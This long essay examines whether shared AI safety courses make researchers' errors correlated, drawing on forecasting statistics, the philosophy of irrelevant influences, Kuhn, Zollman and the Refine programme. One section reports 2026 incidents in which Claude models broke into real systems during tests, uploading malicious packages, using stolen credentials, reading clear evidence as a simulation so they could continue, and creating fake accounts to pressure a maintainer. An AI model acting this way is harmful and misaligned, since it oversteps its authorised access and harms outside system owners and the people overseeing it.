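Unpredictable people aren't necessarily independent. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad flips a coin to decide whether to copy Anna or Beth, each of whom is right 90% of the time. Chad is also right 90% of the time, and nobody can predict his answer, but it adds no information for someone who already knows what Anna and Beth think. Nanda's imaginary newcomer, who picks one of ten researchers at random and adopts that person's views, is in the same position. A survey of 60 such newcomers would find a wide range of opinions, much as the shared-vocabulary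 reading predicts, but a funder who had already asked the ten researchers would learn nothing new from it.

### How many opinions a hundred people amount to

For numerical estimates, such as the probability of a catastrophe, one can calculate how much information is lost when sources are dependent. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled sources with correlated errors and showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

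In the simplest case, n people each give an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. Their errors all have the same standard deviation, s, and any two people's errors have the same correlation, r. When r is 0, one person's error gives no clue to another's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

The error of the group's average is the average of its members' errors. To find the variance of that average (the square of its standard deviation), add up the n individual variances, each s², and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each rs², and divide by n²:

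variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m people would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, which is the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 people are worth about 4.8 independent people, which is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2). As the group grows, this number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here, so even a million people would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

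| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling exists because each person's error has a private part and a part shared with the group. When the correlation r is positive, it equals the shared part's proportion of the error variance. Private errors tend to cancel out in the average, since one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. The shared error is the same for everyone, so adding people doesn't reduce it.

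Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later note on their result, covers how much one more correlated expert adds. If the funder's ten graduates make errors with a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 2.70 independent opinions, and an eleventh would raise this to 2.75. An equally accurate outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 3.70. Even if the outsider's errors were typically twice as large, they would add 0.25, about five times as much as another graduate, if the funder gave the outsider's estimate suitably less weight.

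The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is unlikely if some people also had the same mentor. It still works for a simple average if r is the average correlation across all pairs. Suppose ten fellows work under two mentors, five with each. If the correlation is 0.4 between fellows with the same mentor and 0.1 between the rest, the average is about 0.23 and the ten are worth about 3.2 independent opinions.

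### Shared opinions and shared mistakes

Correlated errors make agreement less valuable, but people can agree closely without them. Barnett points out that if two people each answer five-sixths of questions correctly, they must both be right, and so agree, on at least two-thirds of them, even if neither has ever influenced the other.

People can disagree widely and still share an error. A shared error moves everyone's answer by the same amount, so the spread of answers in a survey reflects only the private part of each person's error. The 59 summit attendees' estimates of the probability of catastrophe had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by only about 3 points. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the same spread would be consistent with a typical error of about 12 points, and no one could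 tell from the survey which case applied.

For a catastrophe that will either happen or not, the "right answer" in this calculation has to mean something like the best estimate anyone could make from the evidence now available. That estimate is hard to determine, which makes r hard to measure. Nobody has measured r for graduates of AI safety courses, so the values used here are only examples.

Researchers could estimate r for questions that have since been settled. Goldman recommends judging experts by their track records, because a claim that only specialists can assess today, such as a prediction of an eclipse a century ahead, may be easy for anyone to check later. Graduates of several courses could forecast a few dozen developments in AI over the next year. If graduates of the same course erred in the same direction more often than graduates of different courses, their errors would be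 correlated. The result might not apply to the probability of catastrophe, which depends on arguments that won't be settled within a year.

A funder who doesn't know r can still reduce the problem by asking for reasons as well as conclusions. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how to combine experts' opinions when they depend on some of the same information. Suppose the funder starts at even odds, and that Adaeze and Piotr have both read an experiment that favours a claim by 3 to 1. Each has also done separate work that favours it by 2 to 1, so each reports odds of 6 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 36 to 1, or 97%, but counts the experiment twice. Counting it once gives the right odds, 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%. If a flaw then made the experiment worthless as evidence, the odds would drop to 4 to 1, or 80%. A funder who had asked only for conclusions could not make either correction.

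### Smaller mistakes or more varied ones

Training people the same way could make their errors more correlated, but it should also make each person's errors smaller. The formula shows how these two effects trade off, though for now any numbers put into it have to be invented.

In a hypothetical group of 100 self-taught people, individual estimates typically miss by 30 percentage points and the errors have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of their average is 900 × 5.95 / 100, so the average typically misses by about 7.3 points. In a second group of 100 people who all took the same course, individual estimates typically miss by only 15 points, but the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their average is 225 × 30.7 / 100, so it typically misses by about 8.3 points. The graduates' average is slightly less accurate, even though they are much more accurate individually, because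 their errors are more correlated.

The graduates would do better as a group only if their correlation, r, were below about 0.23. Halving individual errors cuts their variance to a quarter, so the graduates' value of 1 + 99r can be up to four times the other group's 5.95. That limit is 23.8, which corresponds to an r of 0.23.

With these numbers, the graduates' average is more accurate in any group of fewer than 31 people, because most of the error in a small group is private. The average of ten graduates typically misses by 9.1 points and that of ten self-taught people by 11.4, so a funder who consults ten people should prefer graduates. The self-taught people's average is more accurate only when many judgments are combined, as when a whole field decides what to work on.

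A mixed group can be more accurate than either group alone. If 50 graduates and 50 self-taught people had errors that were correlated within each group as before but unrelated between the groups, the average of all 100 estimates would typically miss by about 5.8 points. In practice, the two groups would probably share some errors because they live at the same time and read some of the same news, which would make the advantage smaller.

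The result of this example depends heavily on the assumptions about both groups. If the course reduced individual errors only to 20 points, the graduates' correlation would have to be below about 0.13 for their average to be more accurate than the self-taught group's. But the self-taught group's correlation of 0.05 may be much too low. Most people who teach themselves about AI safety probably read LessWrong, the same few books, and posts by the people who wrote the course readings. If that gave them a correlation of 0.2, their average would miss by about 13.7 points, far more than the graduates' 8.3. The case against shared courses is therefore weak if people who don't take them read the same forums instead.

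These calculations cover only the accuracy of people's combined estimates, and shared training may help research in other ways. They suggest measuring both whether a course makes participants better informed and whether graduates still make the same mistakes as one another, because a funder needs to know both to judge how much the graduates' agreement is worth.

### What if another course had led elsewhere?

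Hanne's problem is different from the funder's. She has finished *AGI Strategy*, ranks loss of control first among AI risks and can explain why. Then she learns that people who began with another syllabus tend to rank misuse first, and she suspects she would have too if she had started with theirs. Her case is hypothetical, but philosophers have discussed very similar ones.

The best-known example comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen describes identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would almost certainly have had the other's religion if they had been swapped. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their beliefs, even if neither hears a new argument.

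Cohen found that the problem also affected his beliefs about abstract questions. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work in philosophy. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts that he later realised philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that this was, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think the distinction sound.

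Cohen accepted that people have grounds for such beliefs and sometimes reflect on them, but he thought those grounds were no better than the other side's, so upbringing or education explains the difference. He argued that it isn't rational to believe one thing rather than its rival unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than those of someone who believes the rival. If so, a great many ordinary convictions are irrational. Cohen found this hard to accept but couldn't easily say what was wrong with the argument. Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that it is fallacious.

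Hanne might answer that she knows the case for worrying about loss of control in much more depth than the case for worrying about misuse. Cohen rejected this sort of reply. A community that holds a view usually knows the deepest case for it, so the people who took the other course could say the same about misuse. Hanne's answer explains how intelligent people can disagree, but it gives her no reason to think that she is right. Cohen allowed an exception for people who can reasonably consider their grounds overwhelming. For example, someone taught that the earth is round needn't worry about what they would have believed if they had been taught that it is flat.

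Roger White is less troubled by such cases. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a course may have caused Hanne's belief by showing her good evidence, so pointing out that the course caused it is not in itself a criticism.

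According to Vavova, White thinks such discoveries should worry people only when they reveal something else, such as disagreement. He imagines that Harvard had no graduate students, but that Cohen had good reason to think any students there would have rejected the distinction. White grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief, but thinks the explanation is still disagreement, for example because it would show what the able philosophers teaching at Harvard believed. On this view, Hanne should consider that well-informed people rank the threats differently, but it makes no further difference that she might have become one of them.

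White also rejects the idea that people must establish their own reliability without using any of the reasoning in question. He thinks this demand would lead to a very general scepticism, because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once. He concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to "endorse our own reasoning from within".

Vavova agrees that this demand is too strong, but thinks White gives up too much. She describes an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. The researchers then tell them that half the group had first seen hidden images that biased how they read the data. A participant can't reasonably reply that pets do help and so she must have been in the other half, because that reply relies on the belief in doubt. The experimenters could in theory have been biased too, but they have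 no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

Vavova concludes from cases like this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. The principle doesn't lead to general scepticism, because people don't have to prove that they are reliable. She gives no formula for how much to revise, because that depends on how strong the reason is and how much influence it suggests.

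Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard about equally good at training philosophers, and he had chosen Oxford largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one group was wrong, and he had no reason independent of his own view of the distinction to think it was Harvard's. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. He would have had such a reason if, say, Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction had been extremely charismatic and its defender at Oxford dull. He could then have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to have followed their teacher uncritically.

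Hanne can apply the same test by setting aside everything she learned about loss of control and asking whether *AGI Strategy* is likely to be the better guide to ranking threats. Knowing that its graduates had made better forecasts, or that it gave more time to critics, would help her answer, but she can't argue that her course must be better because it puts the right threat first. If the two courses seem equally good and contradict each other, her course's ranking has, on this test, at most an even chance of being right.

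Some philosophers think two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, perhaps because one cares more about simple explanations and the other about how much an explanation covers. Vavova replies that people can still fail by their own standards, so even if these philosophers are right, either group may need to revise its views. If Hanne thinks a threat should rank higher the sooner it could arrive, and notices that she applied this standard to loss of control but not to misuse, she has a reason to revise her ranking, whatever the other group thinks.

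Vavova distinguishes between knowing that you might have been misled and having evidence that you probably were. Hanne's situation is between the two. Different courses put different threats first, and the judges' training seems to have had a lasting effect, but nobody has shown that graduates of different AI safety courses rank threats differently. Hanne has reason to be a little less confident, and would have reason to be much less confident if a proper survey found a large difference.

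She can't recover that confidence by pointing out that nine people in her group agree with her. By Goldman's condition, their agreement is weak evidence if they would probably have agreed whether or not the course was right. She would have better reason for confidence if people who had started with the other syllabus, and knew its best arguments, had come to share her view.

Vavova's principle helps Luis less because it applies to a belief he already has reason to doubt, while his problem is a question he never thought to ask. He can be less sure that the list includes the most serious threat, but that won't tell him what is missing. He would be more likely to find out by reading a syllabus with a different starting point.

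If Hanne's estimate of the chance that loss of control is the most serious threat falls from 70% to 45%, she may still rank it first and could sensibly keep working on it. But she would have less reason to tell the next group of newcomers that the question is settled.

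## The case for common training, and attempts to do without it

A field whose members all start from different assumptions has problems of its own, so Hanne's doubts about her course are not a reason to abolish it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known argument that such a field will make less progress.

### Kuhn's defence of textbooks

In *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963), Kuhn argued that scientific training is narrow and fairly dogmatic, and that this is partly why mature sciences advance quickly. A physics student works through a textbook's problems until new problems start to look like old ones, rather than weighing rival theories of motion and choosing one. Kuhn called the shared achievement behind such a textbook a paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies scientists with both puzzles and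 the tools for solving them.

People who agree on the basics can stop arguing about them and do detailed work that nobody would start without expecting it to produce useful results. They also notice when something goes wrong, because they have firm expectations about what should happen. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after a screen in his laboratory glowed when, according to the physics he knew, it should have stayed dark.

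Shared commitment can also stop people from giving up on a good theory too early. Schindler's *Normal Science* cites Kuhn's example of the Moon's orbit, which didn't seem to fit Newton's law of gravity. Some scientists proposed changing the law, but in 1750, about 60 years after Newton published it, someone found a solution that left it unchanged.

Shared training can also help AI safety researchers notice anomalies, though smaller ones than the glowing screen that led Röntgen to X-rays. Someone who knows the difference between outer and inner alignment can see why it is strange for a game agent trained to collect a coin to run past it, while someone else might just record a low score.

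The philosopher Karl Popper was appalled by the scientist Kuhn described, calling him "a victim of indoctrination" who had learned a technique without asking why it worked. Schindler replies that scientists are right to stay committed to a paradigm while strong evidence supports it and nobody has a better alternative. He also argues that the passages in which Kuhn seems to approve of dogmatism are about how students learn, not how researchers work. In AI safety, students and researchers are harder to tell apart, because a person can go from a first course to publishing research within a year.

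Schindler's reply works only for a paradigm that has earned its support. Kuhn also held this view, writing that nature cannot be forced into an arbitrary set of conceptual boxes, and that normal science, his term for research within a paradigm, is possible "only with very special boxes". AI safety has nothing comparable to Newton's theory. Nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people, and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

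Interpretability and evaluations come closer because they have standard tools and worked examples, so Kuhn's argument is a good defence of most of ARENA's five weeks. It is a much weaker defence of teaching everyone to rank threats in the same way, because few observations could show that a ranking is wrong. Luis's course included no prediction about who would own AI, so what he overlooked would not have appeared as an anomaly.

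Some good arguments for common training don't depend on the field having a paradigm. Without common training, newcomers would spend their first months rediscovering familiar objections, and experienced people would have to keep answering them. Critics such as Garfinkel need it too. And if AGI may be less than ten years away, newcomers can't each take five years to build a framework from scratch. These are strong reasons to have a standard introduction, but having three or four would bring most of the same benefits.

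### When sharing less helps

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study whether groups learn better when all members see each other's results. Simulated scientists repeatedly choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever method currently seems better, then updates that opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. When the new method was better, groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on an answer fastest, but they were more likely to settle on the wrong one than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two colleagues' results.

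A run of bad luck can lead everyone in a well-connected group to abandon the new method at once, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%, and ten teams each try the new one 20 times. If they pool their results and drop the new method when it has succeeded less than half the time, there is about a 7% chance that all ten drop it. If each team looks only at its own 20 trials, two or three teams will probably drop it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in a million. The teams that keep using it can later persuade the others to return to it. This example is much simpler than Zollman's model but has the same mechanism.

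Medicine may have dismissed a correct hypothesis too early. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman describes a large 1954 study that found no bacteria in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s. If the 1954 study had been less influential, more people might have kept looking for bacteria.

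But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), found that sharing less helps only with hard problems, in which the methods differ slightly, the group is small and each scientist collects little data. If the new method in the example worked 70% of the time, the pooled trials would almost never mislead anyone, and the ten teams could share everything and finish sooner. Zollman also found that when people share little and start with very strong opinions, they can stay divided for so long that the group never settles on the better method.

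AI safety is hard in roughly the way these models require, with small teams and scarce, noisy evidence. It may also be short of time, which is a reason to share more. But the 2007 model is about sharing results, and a course mainly affects what people believe before they have any results. The 2010 model is more relevant because varied starting opinions protect a well-connected group in it, in much the same way that poor connections do. So even if everyone in the field read the same three forums, taking different first courses could preserve some variety. However, neither model allows the simulated scientists to invent a third method, so neither is much help to Luis.

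### Refine

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to increase the variety of approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) sets out his reasoning. He thought none of the existing approaches was likely to be enough, so the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. In his view, programmes like MATS could not supply them because fellows picked up "ontological commitments" from their mentors, meaning assumptions about what the problem consists of. He made the same complaint about Ngo's course. He also blamed the belief that newcomers must first read all the existing work, and the lack of feedback for anyone starting alone.

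Shimi's solution was Refine, a three-month incubator that paid five people to develop their own research ideas. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment research makes progress, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Instead of specialist mentors, they had one generalist, Shimi, who aimed to see the value and the faults in almost any approach. None of the five was British or American. Two already had close contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

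Even Refine started with a reading list. Shimi chose five posts that took different views of alignment, but Christiano, Soares and Critch, who wrote three of them, were all on Ngo's list too. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who wrote the other two, were among five established researchers who agreed to judge the participants' work. Participants were supposed to come up with something radically different and then impress judges including two whose views they had just read. It is hard to see who else could have judged the work, but the arrangement probably didn't encourage participants to stray far.

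After the first cohort, Shimi gave Refine 0 out of 5 on its main goal of creating researchers with their own radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he reports that two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from established ones. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. The programme did well by other measures. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend Refine.

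Shimi blamed much of the failure on recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was "no way" this would attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start on alignment immediately, could tolerate the strain of working alone, generated their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Each participant was still weak on at least one of these.

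His third explanation is more awkward for critics of common training. In the ten weeks of feedback, he and the participants had mostly discussed two of his own concepts, so even a generalist mentor had become a shared influence. He concluded that he should have started with a broad tour of the state of the art and had participants look for flaws in existing models of alignment. He had tried to protect newcomers from the field's assumptions, but decided that they had needed to learn more about the field, and sooner.

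Five people are too few to show that the idea can't work. Even a programme that succeeded with one participant in ten, a remarkable rate, would have no successes among five participants about 59% of the time. There was also nothing to compare the result with. When a commenter asked whether MATS had similar statistics, Shimi didn't know of any.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he thought it passed the hard question of how to solve alignment on to somebody else. That might be sensible for someone with plenty of time or no ideas, but he had his own plan, and he believed most other organisers were better at bringing people into the field. He announced no further cohorts. These are good reasons for Shimi to do something else, but a funder can't judge from them whether the field has enough variety.

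### Recruiting from other disciplines

Shimi thought that PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) might succeed where he had failed. The programme recruits people already trained in another discipline, such as physics or neuroscience, to work on AI safety. Shimi described its aim as diversification, not necessarily the creation of new approaches. In his 2022 review, he said its cohort was more diverse than his own, but that it had also had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, like the social sciences.

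Some of the best evidence that outsiders can bring something new comes from research that PIBBSS later supported. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist by training, worked with the physicist Paul Riechers and others on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. They used a theory from physics to predict the geometric pattern that an ideal observer's changing beliefs about those states would form, and then found that pattern inside the networks.

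Someone who had learned interpretability only from the usual papers would probably not have tried this. But it is a new tool for an existing research area, not a new account of how AI could cause harm. Recruits from physics and neuroscience bring methods that safety researchers can recognise as useful. A lawyer like Luis would ask a different question, and lawyers and sociologists are more like the people both programmes struggled to attract.

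### Can events correct shared mistakes?

Defenders of common training can also reply that shared early mistakes matter little because events will expose them. This has partly happened with predictions about the pace of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

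*AI 2027*, which BlueDot used in its course, erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts. People who learned from an AI safety course to take fast progress seriously therefore learned something true that most experts doubted.

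Todd's review partly supports both sides. He and most forecasters had also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he judges that they were right. This fits the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly through the economy even while the models improve quickly. Shorter-term forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, against an actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters, however, underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

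The review also shows that people can make the same mistake without having had the same training. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public learned about AI in very different ways, and nearly all of them erred in the same direction. Todd attributes his own error to the evidence he had in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last. Many others may have interpreted the trend as cautiously as he did.

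Accuracy about the pace of AI is a poor guide to who is right about its danger. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events over the next few years and estimated the risk of human extinction. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, people's accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. Many of the 38 were about slow trends or unlikely events, on which anyone who predicted no change did well, so harder questions might reveal a connection. For now, a funder can't treat a group's success in predicting benchmarks as evidence for its estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

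### What the break-ins bear on

Incidents in which models misbehave are closer to what the courses teach about danger. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

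Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and pursued their task recklessly.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

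These incidents and the forecasting record are strong evidence for some of the claims that courses teach, and almost irrelevant to others.

| Claim that courses teach or discuss | What the evidence adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI could arrive soon | Progress beat most forecasts | How quickly the economy and society will change |
| Trained systems can do harm that nobody intended | The break-ins are real examples | Whether developers rewarded the wrong thing or the models learned the wrong lesson; Anthropic found no single root cause |
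| An AI will seek resources whatever its goal | Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials in order to finish its task | Whether a model would seek lasting power or resist being switched off |
| Tests before release can miss dangerous behaviour | Anthropic's own tests had not warned of anything this severe | How much better tests would help |
| A model may hide its own aims from its overseers | Anthropic found no aims beyond the task in its four cases, and no attempt to evade oversight | Whether more capable models will do this |
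| Loss of control matters more than misuse or concentrated power | Very little | The ranking itself, and whatever the list leaves out |

People's framing also affects what they learn from an incident, and the same incident could make people with different framings each more confident that they had been asking the right question. In July, Anthropic described the first three of its cases as closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it called them misalignment. Both descriptions have some merit, since Anthropic still believes that nothing would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. A security engineer might conclude that companies need better test environments, while a graduate of Ngo's course might conclude that they need better training methods. Luis might ask who compensates the owners of the 15 systems.

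METR is investigating Anthropic's four cases independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Its findings will be better evidence than a company's account of its own models. But METR hires from the same training programmes as much of the field, so it is more likely to catch a mistake in Anthropic's analysis than to question the categories.

### What course organisers could do

The easiest remedy is for participants to write down their views before they read or discuss anything. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested something similar in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. When students saw one another's answers between rounds, their answers converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. A facilitator could spend the first ten minutes of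 a course asking everyone how AI might go badly wrong and collecting their written answers. Luis would probably have written something about ownership, and the facilitator could have returned to it in the last week. The exercise would help less with Piotr, who arrived with his view already formed. The answers would also give organisers a baseline, which nearly all of them lack.

Organisers could also assign the strongest critics, choosing people who believe their own criticism. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a group member who really disagreed did more to stimulate original thinking than one told to argue the other side. A course should therefore use a sceptic's own writing or invite the sceptic, rather than ask a participant who is worried about AI to play one. The critic should also address the main claim, which most of the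 liberal economists on Manne's course for judges did not do.

There is little reason to expect critics to produce agreement. In the 2022 tournament, people with opposing views tried to persuade each other for months, but at the end the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament also gave a good argument for keeping both groups, because on the questions with known answers, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

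Recruiting from other fields has the most encouraging evidence. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to thousands of outside scientists. People whose expertise was further from the problem's field were more likely to submit a winning solution. This was a much easier setting, because the companies could test whether a solution worked, while a safety programme has to judge whether an unfamiliar question matters. Adding one outsider can improve a group's average judgement as much as adding several more graduates of the shared course, but only if the group takes the outsider's views into account.

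The example of Refine suggests that a fellowship that wants a sociologist has to advertise where sociologists look for jobs, then teach them the existing arguments quickly and thoroughly. It should also let them pursue their own question long enough to find out whether it is productive, which few three-month programmes with preset projects can do.

Organisers could also vary the order of a course. BlueDot could randomly assign half of its discussion groups to begin with loss of control and the other half to begin with concentration of power. Everyone would cover both topics by the end, so graduates would still share a vocabulary. If the two halves then ranked the two risks differently, BlueDot would have measured how much the first week matters, and its graduates would be less likely to share one blind spot.
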